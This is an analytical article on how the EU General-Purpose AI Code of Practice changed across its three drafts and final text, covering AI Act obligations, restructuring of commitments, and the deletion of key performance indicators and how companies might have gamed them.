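# The Drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the Charge That It Was Watered Down

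## The code, the law behind it and how it was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text on how developers of large AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. Three drafts came out between November 2024 and March 2025, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The texts differ considerably, and critics have accused the drafters of watering the code down. That charge is hard to judge without knowing what the Act requires regardless of the code, because the drafters could not change the Act and the code commits only those who sign it.

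### What the Act requires

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into many different products. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the typical example. The legal definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies however the model reaches the market. The provider is the company or other body that develops or commissions such a model and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that never sells its model but builds it into its own public product is normally a provider too.

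Article 53 gives providers four duties. The Union amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* still lists all four. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders who have formally reserved their rights. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

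Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gustavo Gil Gasiola, Verfassungsblog, 2025) quotes the definition, which covers risks that have "a significant impact on the Union market" because of a model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and that can spread at scale along the value chain. Under Recital 111 of the Act, as given in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its reach alone gives it a significant impact on the internal market.

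Providers of these models have further duties under Article 55. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* contains the 2024 wording, which was in force while the experts were drafting. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity.

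None of this is very specific. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model against the state of the art, but doesn't specify who should do the testing, how long it should take or what result should hold up a release. Most arguments about the code are over details that the law leaves open.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them against new models only from August 2026, and against models already on the market only from August 2027, as the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) notes in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

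### What a code of practice can and cannot do

Article 56 provides for the code. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, it requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that "contribute to the proper application" of the Act and should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate, and they have found that this one is, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission may also give a code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, under the version of Article 56 on ai-act-law.eu. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, *Article 56* would have allowed the Commission to write common rules itself, which gave companies a reason to prefer a code they had some influence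 over.

Signing the code is voluntary. A provider that signs and adheres to it may use it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard from a European standards body). Unlike the code, such a standard gives providers that meet it a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and Article 55 has the same rule for models with systemic risk. The Commission argues that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way.

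The limit on the code's legal effect barely changed across the four texts. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". The same words appear in the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) ties the phrase to the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 but otherwise keeps it.

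The AI Office could therefore find a company in breach of the Act even if it followed the code fully, and a company that refused to sign the code could still comply with the Act. No edit to the code can lower a statutory duty, and all three drafts include a clause under which a gap in the code does not absolve providers of the most advanced models from dealing with systemic risk. But when the statutory duty is as general as "assess and mitigate", the code is likely to shape what the regulator accepts as enough, so watering it down can matter a great deal in practice even though the law hasn't changed.

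### Who wrote it

The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who led four working groups. The chairs said the criteria were expertise, experience, independence (including an absence of financial interests), and gender and geographic diversity.

Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright, with Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chairs. The other three groups each covered part of systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical mitigation, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance inside companies, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. The final Safety and Security chapter, which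 concerns only the most advanced models, lists the nine people from these three groups as its authors.

The chairs wrote the drafts with input from many stakeholders. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) counts around 1,000 in the process; Gasiola puts the number at more than 1,400. These participants could speak in working-group meetings and send written comments. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs because, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they are the code's "main addressees". For the last round, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The AI Office coordinated the process and gave the chairs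 legal advice, as they acknowledged in the second draft.

### The four texts and the feedback

| Stage | Date | Written comments due | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | closed September 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | no public count known |
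| Final text | 10 July 2025 | none | none |

The three counts come from the chairs' opening statement to the third draft. Earlier mentions of the consultation use rounder figures ("nearly 430" in the first draft), but the difference is trivial. The final Safety and Security chapter has no such statement, and a figure for the third draft does not seem to be public.

These numbers measure how many people wrote in, not who asked for which change or whose requests the chairs granted. If a draft became less strict after a round of comments, that alone is not evidence that companies obtained the change.

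The chairs had five weeks between the first and second drafts. They acknowledged that they had concentrated on clarifying and adding detail, and had not made all the parts fit together. The third draft followed almost twelve weeks later, in March. No other public draft appeared in the four months before the final text was published in July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Anyone tracing changes made between March and July can therefore compare only the third draft and the final text, without an intermediate version like the second draft.

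### How to test for dilution

"Watered down" can mean several things, and a provision may get worse in one respect while it improves in another. Dilution here means any change that leaves a provider with less of a duty than an earlier text did, or with a duty that is harder to hold it to. Five questions cover the ground:

- Is the duty weaker? The plainest case is a verb, when "commit to" becomes "are encouraged to".
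- Is it vaguer? A number or a named method may give way to "appropriate".
- Is it narrower, so that it covers fewer risks, models or companies?
- Does it bite later, say after release where it used to apply before?
- Is it harder to check? A promise can keep its full wording and lose the record or yardstick by which an outsider could tell whether the company had kept it.

A provision's force depends on its position as well as its wording. In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues use "Signatories commit to" for the top-level commitments and "Signatories will" for the specific measures under them. In the recitals, the introductory clauses that guide interpretation, signatories only "recognise" that something is important or should happen. A sentence moved from a measure to a recital loses most of its force even if its wording barely changes, which is easy to overlook. It is just as easy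 to assume that a passage missing from one measure has been lost when it has moved intact to another measure or an appendix.

Each of the five questions also needs something to compare the text with, and there are three candidates.

Comparison with the earlier draft shows better than anything else how the text was changing, but the chairs had not committed to keeping what was in an early draft. In the second draft they warned that taking up a piece of feedback "does not guarantee its inclusion in the final Code", and added that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet got to them. A provision that appears in December and is gone by March may have been an idea the chairs rejected when they reconsidered it.

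Lawyers also compared the drafts with the Act itself from early on. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft introduced obligations that are not in the Act. A commentary published on 8 April by Verfassungsblog (2025) argued the same of the third draft, and said the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the text unamended. If this is right, some of the cuts that critics deplore only brought the code back in line with the law. But the Act is so general that almost any concrete requirement looks like an addition to it. The dispute is often about whether a given test or deadline is a new obligation or just spells out what "state of the art" means.

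Another baseline is what companies were already doing. A code that requires less than current practice changes nothing when a company signs it, though it may still keep the company from lowering its standards later.

Whether a draft looks watered down can depend on whether it is compared with the previous draft, the Act or company practice, as an invented example shows. Suppose one draft commits signatories to giving an outside team 20 working days to test each new model before release, and the next draft cuts this to ten. This is a large dilution of the earlier draft because it halves the testing time. The ten-day version still goes beyond the wording of the Act, since Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but mentions neither an outside team nor a number of days. A developer that currently gives outside testers five days would have to double that to comply with the code,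 while one that gives them fifteen could cut a third of the time and still comply.

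## How the structure changed across the four texts

The first draft of the code had 22 top-level headings and the final text has 12. This drop of almost half is a poor measure of how the number of duties changed, because the chairs kept changing what got its own heading. They split some headings, merged many more and moved two into appendices. Almost every heading from the early drafts has a traceable successor in the final text, although some of the duties underneath changed.

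### The four documents

The chairs called the European Commission's first draft "light in detail". It has 22 Measures, five on documentation and copyright for all providers and 17 on systemic risk. The 17 contain 45 Sub-Measures, many only a sentence long. The chairs planned a third level, the key performance indicators (KPIs), but had not written it yet. The draft also has more than 20 boxes of open questions, some about things that the surrounding text depends on. Sub-Measure 9.3, for instance, has signatories sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, and the chairs ask in the box underneath what those tiers will be. They explained that they wanted broad agreement on the structure first, had been short of time, and meant to settle the details last to keep them up to date.

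The first draft is a good baseline for judging which subjects the chairs meant to cover, but a weak one for judging detail, because almost any later text will look more specific.

The second draft, five weeks later, renamed the levels. The top level became Commitments, 21 in all (two for all providers, 19 for systemic risk), and the level below became Measures. Many Measures now came with sample KPIs, which the chairs described as preliminary. The chairs also added boxes headed "Explanation of changes", which said where a provision had come from and why they had altered it. These boxes are the draft's most useful feature for tracing changes. They record splits, moves and at least one deletion, of a rule that the report sent to the AI Office must match the one the company used internally.

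By March there were 18 Commitments, two for all providers and 16 for systemic risk. The European Commission's third draft sets them out in just 12 pages and puts the Measures in separate documents on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The chairs removed the KPIs and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They also added a form to the transparency document so that providers can record all the required information in one place. The safety part has a new appendix with advice for the AI Office on how to review and update the code, a subject the chairs had put off in both earlier drafts.

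The final text has three chapters, which the European Commission describes as separately authored. The transparency and copyright chapters have one Commitment each, and the Safety and Security chapter has ten. The Safety and Security chapter also has its own objectives, recitals, glossary and appendices, so it can be read without the other two. In their statement on that chapter, in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs give OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models it covers.

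### Where the headings went

The number of top-level items for systemic risk alone went from 17 in the first draft to 19 in the second, 16 in the third and ten in the final text. In the table, the first-draft numbers are Measures and the rest are Commitments, unless marked otherwise.

| Subject | First draft (17) | Second draft (19) | Third draft (16) | Final text (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | 6 | 3 | no Commitment | Appendix 1 |
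| Safety and Security Framework | 7 | 4 | II.1 | 1 |
| Assessment over the model's lifecycle | 11 | 6 | II.2 | 1 (Measure 1.2) |
| Checking the Framework | 16 | 15 | II.9 | 1 (Measure 1.3) |
| Risk identification | 8 | 7 | II.3 | 2 |
| Risk analysis | 9 | 8 | II.4 | 3 |
| Evidence collection | 10 | 10 | II.4 | 3 and Appendix 3 |
| Comparing risk with the tiers | no separate Measure | 9 | II.5 | 4 |
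| Decision to develop or release | 14 | 13 | II.5 | 4 |
| Safety mitigations | 12 | 11 | II.6 | 5 |
| Security mitigations | 12 | 12 | II.7 | 6 |
| Model Reports | 13 | 5 | II.8 | 7 |
| Responsibility within the company | 15 | 14 | II.10 | 8 |
| Whistleblowing | 19 | 18 | II.13 | 8 (Measure 8.3) |
| Independent external assessment | 17 | 16 | II.11 | Appendix 3.5 |
| Serious incidents | 18 | 17 | II.12 | 9 |
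| Notifications to the AI Office | 20 | 19 | II.14 | parts in 1 and 7 |
| Documentation | 21 | 20 | II.15 | 10 |
| Public transparency | 22 | 21 | II.16 | 10 |

The two extra headings in the December draft added no new subjects. They came from splitting a Measure on mitigations into separate Commitments on safety and security, and from giving the comparison of risks with tiers its own Commitment.

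The March draft removed three headings. It no longer made the list of systemic risks a Commitment. It also merged evidence collection with risk analysis, and the decision on whether to go ahead with a model with the comparison against risk tiers.

Six more Commitments disappeared between the third draft and the final text. Those on the Framework, lifecycle assessments and checks on the Framework merged into one, as did those on documentation and public transparency. Whistleblower protection, previously a separate Commitment, became part of a Measure on "healthy risk culture". Independent external assessment moved to Appendix 3.5, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on the Krisyotam wiki. Notifications also lost their heading.

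A provision moved to an appendix can still be binding. Measure 2.1 of the final chapter requires signatories to identify "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4", so the list binds them through that Measure. External assessment also remains a requirement, with exemptions, but its name now suggests a narrower duty. The third draft's Commitment covered external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the appendix concerns model evaluations.

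The heading on notifications came closest to disappearing, but two of its functions are easy to find. Companies must give the AI Office their Framework under Measure 1.4 and their Model Reports under Commitment 7. Article 52 of the Act requires them to tell the Commission when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, so that duty applies whatever the code contains, and the final text uses the notice to set one of the deadlines for the Framework. The third draft also had signatories offer clarifications to the AI Office on request, including through interviews. That promise does not appear in the list of final Commitments and Measures in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), though a summary of that length could have left it out.

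Freshfields describes the fall from 16 commitments to ten as "consolidation rather than removal of commitments", with technical content moved to annexes. The mapping supports this. The firm also lists four substantive changes since March, some of which tighten the requirements while others loosen them. For example, signatories must keep records of serious incidents for longer, but they no longer have to meet a fixed minimum level of security.

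### Following risk assessment through the four texts

Risk assessment shows how the number of headings can fall while most of the duties stay. It has three basic steps. A company identifies the risks its model might pose. It analyses how each of them could come about and how likely that is. Then it evaluates the result, which means comparing the estimated risk with the level it has said it will accept. ("Risk evaluation" in this sense is different from "model evaluation", which means testing the model and belongs to the analysis.)

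In the first draft, risk assessment takes up Measures 8 to 10. Under Measure 8, companies identify risks using the draft's list. Under Measure 9, they work out the pathways to harm, define tiers of severity and forecast when their models will trigger warning indicators. Measure 10, on collecting evidence, is mostly about testing models and has nine Sub-Measures.

The second draft divides the same material among Commitments 7 to 10. It keeps headings for identification, analysis and evidence collection, and adds one for evaluation. It moves the tiers and the forecasts from risk analysis to Measures 4.2 and 4.4, which cover the Framework.

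The third draft uses three headings here, II.3 to II.5. It drops the title "Evidence collection", but II.4 commits signatories to using "model-independent information and state-of-the-art model evaluations" in their analysis. These were the two main kinds of evidence in the December draft. II.5 covers the comparison with acceptable levels, and signatories commit to using that comparison in deciding whether to proceed.

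The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues keeps the three headings as Commitments 2 to 4. Commitment 2 now includes a separate Measure on writing scenarios for each risk. Commitment 3 has five parts: gathering background information, testing the model, modelling the risk, estimating the risk, and monitoring the model once it is on the market. The rules for the tests are in Appendix 3. The tiers and forecasts remain part of the Framework, in Measure 1.1.

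The provision on background information keeps recognisable wording across the texts, but the heading over it disappeared and its list of suggested methods got longer. In the first draft, Sub-Measure 10.1 suggests literature reviews, analysis of competitors, and forecasts of trends such as algorithmic efficiency and the use of computing power. The second draft adds historical incident data. In the final text, Measure 3.1 keeps the literature reviews, incident data and trend forecasts, and adds web searches and reviews of training data for signs of tampering.

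Two other duties are weaker in the final text. In the second draft, companies had to estimate when they would reach each risk tier they had not yet reached, and to describe the milestones they expected on the way. Under the final Measure 1.1, they estimate only when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They must justify the estimate, including its assumptions, but a company at the bottom of a four-tier scale no longer has to say when it expects to reach the top. This change took place under the Framework heading, which all four texts have.

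Sharing also seems to have been demoted from a commitment to a statement of principle. Under Measure 10.8 of the second draft, signatories committed to making their best practices for collecting evidence widely accessible, and to striving to make their testing tools available, especially to other developers and outside evaluators. In the final chapter, sharing appears in a recital, where signatories "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", and Freshfields' list of the final Measures doesn't include it. Neither this loss nor the earlier one changes the number of Commitments.

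### Whether "streamlined" meant shorter

The third draft was longer than the second, although the chairs said they had concentrated on "streamlining the structure of the Code" and the European Commission (2025) announced "a more streamlined structure".

The word counts below are estimates based on the character counts of published copies, at a little over seven characters per word. They leave out the chairs' opening statements, the drafting plans, the tables of contents and the first draft's conclusion, which mostly repeats that draft's opening.

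| Text | Whole text, in words | Systemic-risk part, in words |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | about 10,000 | about 6,000 |
| Second draft | about 23,000 | about 17,000 |
| Third draft | 26,000 to 28,000 | perhaps 20,000 |
| Final text | no estimate | about 15,000 |

The third draft's total comes from a web copy of the European Commission's text that appears to contain all the parts. The lower figure allows for the Commitments appearing twice, in the opening list and above their Measures. Even by that figure, the third draft is more than a tenth longer than the second. The second draft's total includes the sample KPIs, which the third left out, so the rest of the text grew by more than the difference between the totals.

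The top level had become shorter. The March draft set out all 18 Commitments in a few pages and left the details to the other documents. The chairs were fairly open about this, listing "adding essential details" as an aim alongside streamlining and simplifying.

A real shortening probably came only between March and July. The third draft's figure for systemic risk assumes that its other parts were about as long as in December, so it is the least certain number in the table. If it is roughly right, the final Safety and Security chapter is about a quarter shorter than the part it replaced. It is still more than twice as long as the corresponding part of the first draft, although it has fewer headings at both levels, with ten Commitments and 32 Measures against 17 Measures and 45 Sub-Measures. (Freshfields' list gives a 33rd, Measure 3.6, but the chapter's own list for Commitment 3 stops at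 3.5.)

Word counts are a poor measure of strictness, however. Some of the text added in the second draft only offers options. Measure 11.1 lists six kinds of safety mitigation, from filtering training data to restricting access, but signatories "are encouraged to consider" them and need not adopt any particular one. Exemptions also add words while removing duties. The length comparison therefore shows that the drafts did not get steadily shorter, but not which text required more of companies.

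### Why the chairs restructured the text

The second draft contains the best record of the chairs' reasons. Some respondents had found the scope and structure of the Framework unclear, so the chairs gathered requirements for it that had been "previously spread throughout the Code". They rearranged risk identification, analysis and evaluation to follow existing risk management standards more closely, while trying not to prescribe too rigid a process. They merged the Measures on responsibility within a company because the first draft had assumed separate executive and board levels, which not every company has.

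In a box in the second draft, the AI Office gave a separate reason for moving the list of systemic risks out of the main text. It pointed out that "systemic risk" is a legal concept that must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the code. It suggested that parts of the list "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. The chairs kept a list in the code, but as an appendix.

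They gave only general reasons for the changes in the third draft: a clearer structure, more detail and a simpler text. The Commission added that the improvements were based on feedback on the second draft. This is vague but believable, because the second draft needed reorganising whether or not anyone wanted it weaker. Its Measure 5.1 refers to a Measure 9.8 and its Measure 5.2 to a Measure 9.3, but neither exists, because Commitment 9 has no Measures. The intended passages are evidently in Commitment 10. Measure 4.2 cites Commitment 6 for the identification of risks, which is in Commitment 7. One KPI appears twice, the second time under a Measure to which it doesn't belong.

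The chairs wrote the first draft on the assumption that only a small number of models and companies would fall under the rules on systemic risk. They warned that if the number grew, they might also have to restructure the code by introducing a more detailed system of tiers aimed at the most dangerous models. This never became necessary, and by March they reported that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm their assumption.

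The largest reduction, from 16 headings to ten, is also the least explained. In the third draft, the chairs gave some notice of further tidying by saying that the text did not yet have the "clarity and coherence" they expected of the final version. But the final Safety and Security chapter goes straight from its title page to its objectives and recitals, with no note on what the chairs changed after March.

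## The key performance indicators and why they were dropped

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a metric for showing that a company has carried out one of the code's Measures. The chairs promised KPIs in the first draft, offered 49 examples for systemic risk in the second, and removed all of them in the third. This is probably the largest single deletion in the drafting process, because it removed an entire level of the code. No KPI ever bound a company, since nobody could sign a draft, so the deletion ended a plan for measuring compliance. Whether that diluted the code depends on how good the plan was. Some of the KPIs would have given the AI Office something concrete to check, but many only repeated the Measures, and a few would have rewarded companies for collecting less evidence.

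### Promised, drafted and deleted

The chairs left key performance indicators (KPIs) out of the European Commission's first draft for lack of time, but said this was "not a final decision". They described the purpose of KPIs as "evidencing compliance".

They did explain how they hoped to use KPIs. A provision on a severe risk might come with many KPIs, so that a company would have to act on the risk or show convincingly that the harm was extremely unlikely. KPIs could also form part of "if-then" rules, guiding the mitigations a company would need if testing showed that its model had a certain dangerous capability. In its announcement, reproduced in EOC's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission was a little more guarded and promised KPIs in the final text only "where relevant".

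In the second draft, the chairs labelled each KPI in the systemic-risk part "potential" and asked for feedback on the whole set. They also revised their drafting principles so that KPIs "tracked" Measures, rather than providing evidence of compliance as they had in November. Neither wording, nor anything else in the second draft, establishes what would happen to a company that missed a target.

The KPIs had large gaps. Only ten of the 19 systemic-risk Commitments had one, and 16 of the 49 KPIs belonged to Commitment 10, on collecting evidence. No KPI covered the choice of safety mitigations, the decision to release a model or the reporting of serious incidents. Outside assessment before release, one of the most disputed subjects in the code, also had none, although outside assessment after release had six. The chairs again blamed lack of time for the missing KPIs, so they probably didn't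 omit subjects because they thought them unimportant.

In March, the chairs dropped the KPIs from the European Commission's third draft and said nobody should expect any in the final version, which has none. They also removed multiple KPIs and if-then rules from their drafting principles. In December they had wanted to balance flexibility against "specific requirements and performance indicators", but in March they replaced that phrase with "specific commitments".

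### What the KPIs measured

Of the 49 KPIs, 25 had a numerical target. Most of the rest called for a document, a policy or a particular role in the company, such as a Chief Risk Officer at larger providers, and a few set deadlines, including some for publishing reports. The table gives examples of each main type from the second draft. "Top tier" means the highest of the risk levels that a company defines for its models.

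| Type | What the KPI measured | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Commitments 6 to 21 with procedures in the company's Framework (4.1.1) | 100% |
| Completeness | Identified risks with a defined unacceptable tier (4.2.1) | 100% |
| Frequency | Top-tier evaluations that the company re-runs every six months (6.4.1) | 100% |
| Quality | Top-tier evaluations that are state of the art (10.2.1) | 80% |
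| Quality | Evaluations with high internal and external validity (10.3.1) | 75% |
| Quality | Top-tier evaluations that someone has reproduced (10.3.2) | 50% |
| Resources | Engineering hours on elicitation for top-tier evaluations, compared with the largest non-safety project (10.4.1) | 75% |
| Resources | Research hours that staff spend on exploratory safety research (10.7.1) | 10% |
| Monitoring | Top-tier risks with at least three forms of monitoring after release (10.12.1) | 75% |
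| Access | Time for outside assessors to get access to a released model (16.2.3) | 30 days |
| Self-judgement | Result of the company's adequacy and adherence assessments (15.2) | "positive" |

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Without it, a company can underestimate what a determined user could get the model to do. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true of the test itself, and not the product of a small sample or of test questions leaking into the training data. It has external validity if the result is also evidence of how the model behaves outside the test.

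All 49 KPIs measured what the company had done, how well it had done it or how much effort it had put in, and none measured how dangerous a model was. That is a reasonable way to check compliance with a code, but a company could have met every target and still released a model with serious risks.

The nine KPIs with a 100% target added very little. Under Measure 4.1, for example, companies already committed to documenting their procedures for Commitments 6 to 21, and the 100% target only required them to keep that commitment. KPI 4.3.1 set a 100% target for the share of risk tiers with described mitigations, but a company could also count a tier by stating that no suitable mitigations existed yet.

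Other targets were arguably looser than the Measures they tracked. For the most severe risks, Measure 10.4 committed companies to "roughly matching" the elicitation effort on their leading non-safety research projects. The KPI put this at 75%, which is a generous reading of "roughly". Measure 6.4 had companies reassess risk at least every six months, but they could meet KPI 6.4.2 by re-running only half of the evaluations for lower tiers on that schedule. A company might have cited such targets to justify doing less than the Measures required, so deleting them may have made the text slightly stricter.

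The KPIs worth keeping were those that put a number on something the Measure left open, and it's hard to argue that these were redundant. Under Measure 16.2, outside researchers would get secure and "non-restrictive" access to released models, but there was no deadline. KPI 16.2.3 gave companies 30 days from a formal request, "barring exceptional circumstances". KPI 16.2.4 called for a policy that would let those researchers publish their findings after a 60-day notification period, which the Measure doesn't mention. Under Measure 10.7, companies would do exploratory work "appropriate to the size of their organisation", which KPI 10.7.1 set at a tenth of all research hours.

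The targets varied by company. Small and medium-sized enterprises had a target of zero for exploratory research, sharing guidance and tools, and making evaluations portable (usable by other researchers with little extra work). Providers that released only open-source models, even very large ones, also had a target of zero for exploratory research (KPI 10.7.1).

### How a company could score better with less evidence

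The chairs knew about the risk of gaming before they wrote any KPIs. In the first and second drafts, they said that KPIs should be robust against circumvention and avoid unnecessary proxies (measures that are easy to count but only stand in for what matters), but several of their own examples do not meet this standard.

A company could meet KPI 10.2.1, with its target of 80% for state-of-the-art evaluations in the top tier, by giving the AI Office less evidence. The KPI counts only the evaluations that a company uses in its Model Report. If a company uses ten and seven are state of the art, it scores 70% and misses the target. It could reach 80% by replacing one of the three weaker evaluations with a state-of-the-art one, or by keeping all ten and adding five new state-of-the-art ones (12 out of 15). But it could also drop two of the weaker evaluations and score 87.5% (7 out of 8) with no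 new work.

The weaker evaluations might also have been useful. Measure 10.3 allowed companies to depart from full scientific rigour for preliminary and exploratory research, and a rough early test can reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for. But every such test in the report would have lowered the company's score for rigour, and probably its score for the state of the art.

The same weakness appears wherever a company controls the total used to calculate a percentage. For example, KPI 5.2.2, the only percentage in the set with no target, measured the share of a company's documented departures from rigour that came with a detailed technical description. A departure that was never documented would not have counted against the company. KPI 4.1.1 doesn't have this problem, because a company can't reduce the number of Commitments in the code.

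Companies also had a lot of say over what counted as a success. Measure 10.2 defined an evaluation method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators of a model's capabilities, tendencies or effects. No one was going to poll the researchers, so each company would decide which of its own tests qualified, although the AI Office could rule out methods it considered insufficiently rigorous.

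The resource targets depended on how companies accounted for their work. If a company's largest non-safety project involved 8,000 hours of elicitation work, the 75% target would require 6,000 hours for its top-tier evaluations. If the company split that project into two equal ones on paper, the target would fall to 3,000 hours. The target for exploratory research counted only the hours of internal staff, so work by outsiders paid to look for flaws would not have counted, although Measure 10.7 encouraged companies to include civil society perspectives.

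Under KPI 15.2, companies had to assess whether their Framework was adequate and whether they had followed it, and they met the KPI if the results were positive. Their own staff could carry out the assessments. The chairs explained that the adequacy assessment was meant to help a company find insufficient practices while it still had time to change them, but an internal auditor who found any would have caused the company to miss the KPI. KPI 15.4 called for an external auditor but also required a positive result, which would have given companies a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

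KPI 15.5 required a provider's Framework to be comparable in rigour to those of other providers with similar risks. This might have helped if one provider had fallen well behind the rest, but all of them would still have met the KPI if their Frameworks had become weaker together.

The rest of the draft would have prevented some of this. Measure 5.2 required a Model Report to include risk assessment results from the model's whole lifecycle, so a company that ran ten tests and reported eight would probably have broken that Measure. It could have avoided a breach by planning only eight tests, although Commitment 10 also called for "thorough" evidence collection.

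There were also simple fixes, such as adding a minimum of ten evaluations to the 80% target, which would have made it pointless to drop the two weaker ones. Gaming is therefore a good reason to rewrite many of these KPIs, but a weaker reason to abandon KPIs altogether. The chairs removed them all, including the 30-day deadline for access, which is fairly hard to game apart from its exception for unusual circumstances.

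### What fixed numbers could have done

The first argument for KPIs is that they make companies easier to compare. If five companies all write that their evaluations are rigorous and state of the art, an outsider learns almost nothing about which is more careful. But if one has had 60% of its top-tier evaluations reproduced and another 10%, the difference is obvious. In Commitment 20 of the second draft, the chairs said they wanted documentation that would make it easy to compare results between providers and even to analyse them automatically. KPIs would have suited that aim well, but only if the companies had counted in the same way and reported the results. Commitment 20's list of documents doesn't mention KPI results, though a general duty to record adherence to the code would probably have covered them.

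KPIs would also have made enforcement easier. Even though they would not have been law, a signatory that missed one would have had to explain why. If a signatory kept outside researchers waiting for four months, the AI Office could point to a 30-day target and ask what exceptional circumstances justified the delay. Without a target, the AI Office has to argue that four months is unreasonable. The company can answer that setting up secure access is complicated, and it will usually know more about this than the regulator does.

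A numerical target also makes later weakening easy to see. Anyone could notice if a future version of the code cut a target from 80% to 60%, but the text would stay the same if companies and regulators gradually came to accept less as "state of the art".

However, numerical targets go out of date. An evaluation that clearly separates safe models from dangerous ones can become useless once every new model gets top marks, and the second draft cites such "saturated" benchmarks as an example of methods that are no longer state of the art. The chairs accepted that KPIs would need quick updates, but in December they had not yet written the rules for reviewing the code. Targets also cost money to track. To calculate the elicitation figure, a company would have to log engineering hours for each evaluation and for its largest commercial project, and the time spent on logging might have been better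 spent on the tests themselves.

The chairs also did not explain how they arrived at the 80%, the 75% or the 10%, so a company could fairly ask why 80% was adequate and 75% was not. This is a weakness in a set of examples. It would matter less in a regulatory target after a few years of reports, when the AI Office could compare the target with what companies had achieved.

### What remained in the later wording

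The third draft kept some of the content of the deleted KPIs, mostly where a Measure had already covered it. Under Measure II.1.2, companies had to justify how they chose each risk tier, including how it related to a harmful outcome. They also had to describe the mitigations for each tier, or state where none existed yet. These duties overlap almost completely with KPIs 4.2.1 and 4.3.1, but they had also been in the December Measures. The chairs did narrow them by requiring tiers only for the risks on the code's own list and making them optional for any others that a company identified.

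The forecasting requirement became narrower but more demanding. KPI 4.4.1 had called for a timeline for every risk tier the company had not yet reached. The third draft required estimates only for tiers that depended on specific model capabilities, but companies also had to give their assumptions and reasons, and use numbers where possible. The chairs explained that capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes such as widespread economic damage.

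The third draft replaced the demand for a positive assessment with a better requirement. Under Commitment II.9, companies would assess whether their Framework was adequate and update it in response to the findings, so a critical assessment would lead to a correction instead of a missed target.

The copyright chairs were the most explicit about what they had kept, writing that they had moved features of some KPIs into the copyright Measures. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* also noted this. There is no equivalent statement for the safety and security KPIs.

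At least one loss went beyond the KPIs. The second draft required released models to be reassessed every six months, both in Measure 6.4 and in the two KPIs under it. The third draft replaced this fixed cycle with more flexible triggers, which the chairs said was "to ensure the Code does not create unnecessary work". A regulator would then have to judge whether a change was important enough to trigger a reassessment, rather than just check whether six months had passed. This diluted the duty in the sense that it became harder to check, even if the new triggers sometimes led to an earlier assessment.

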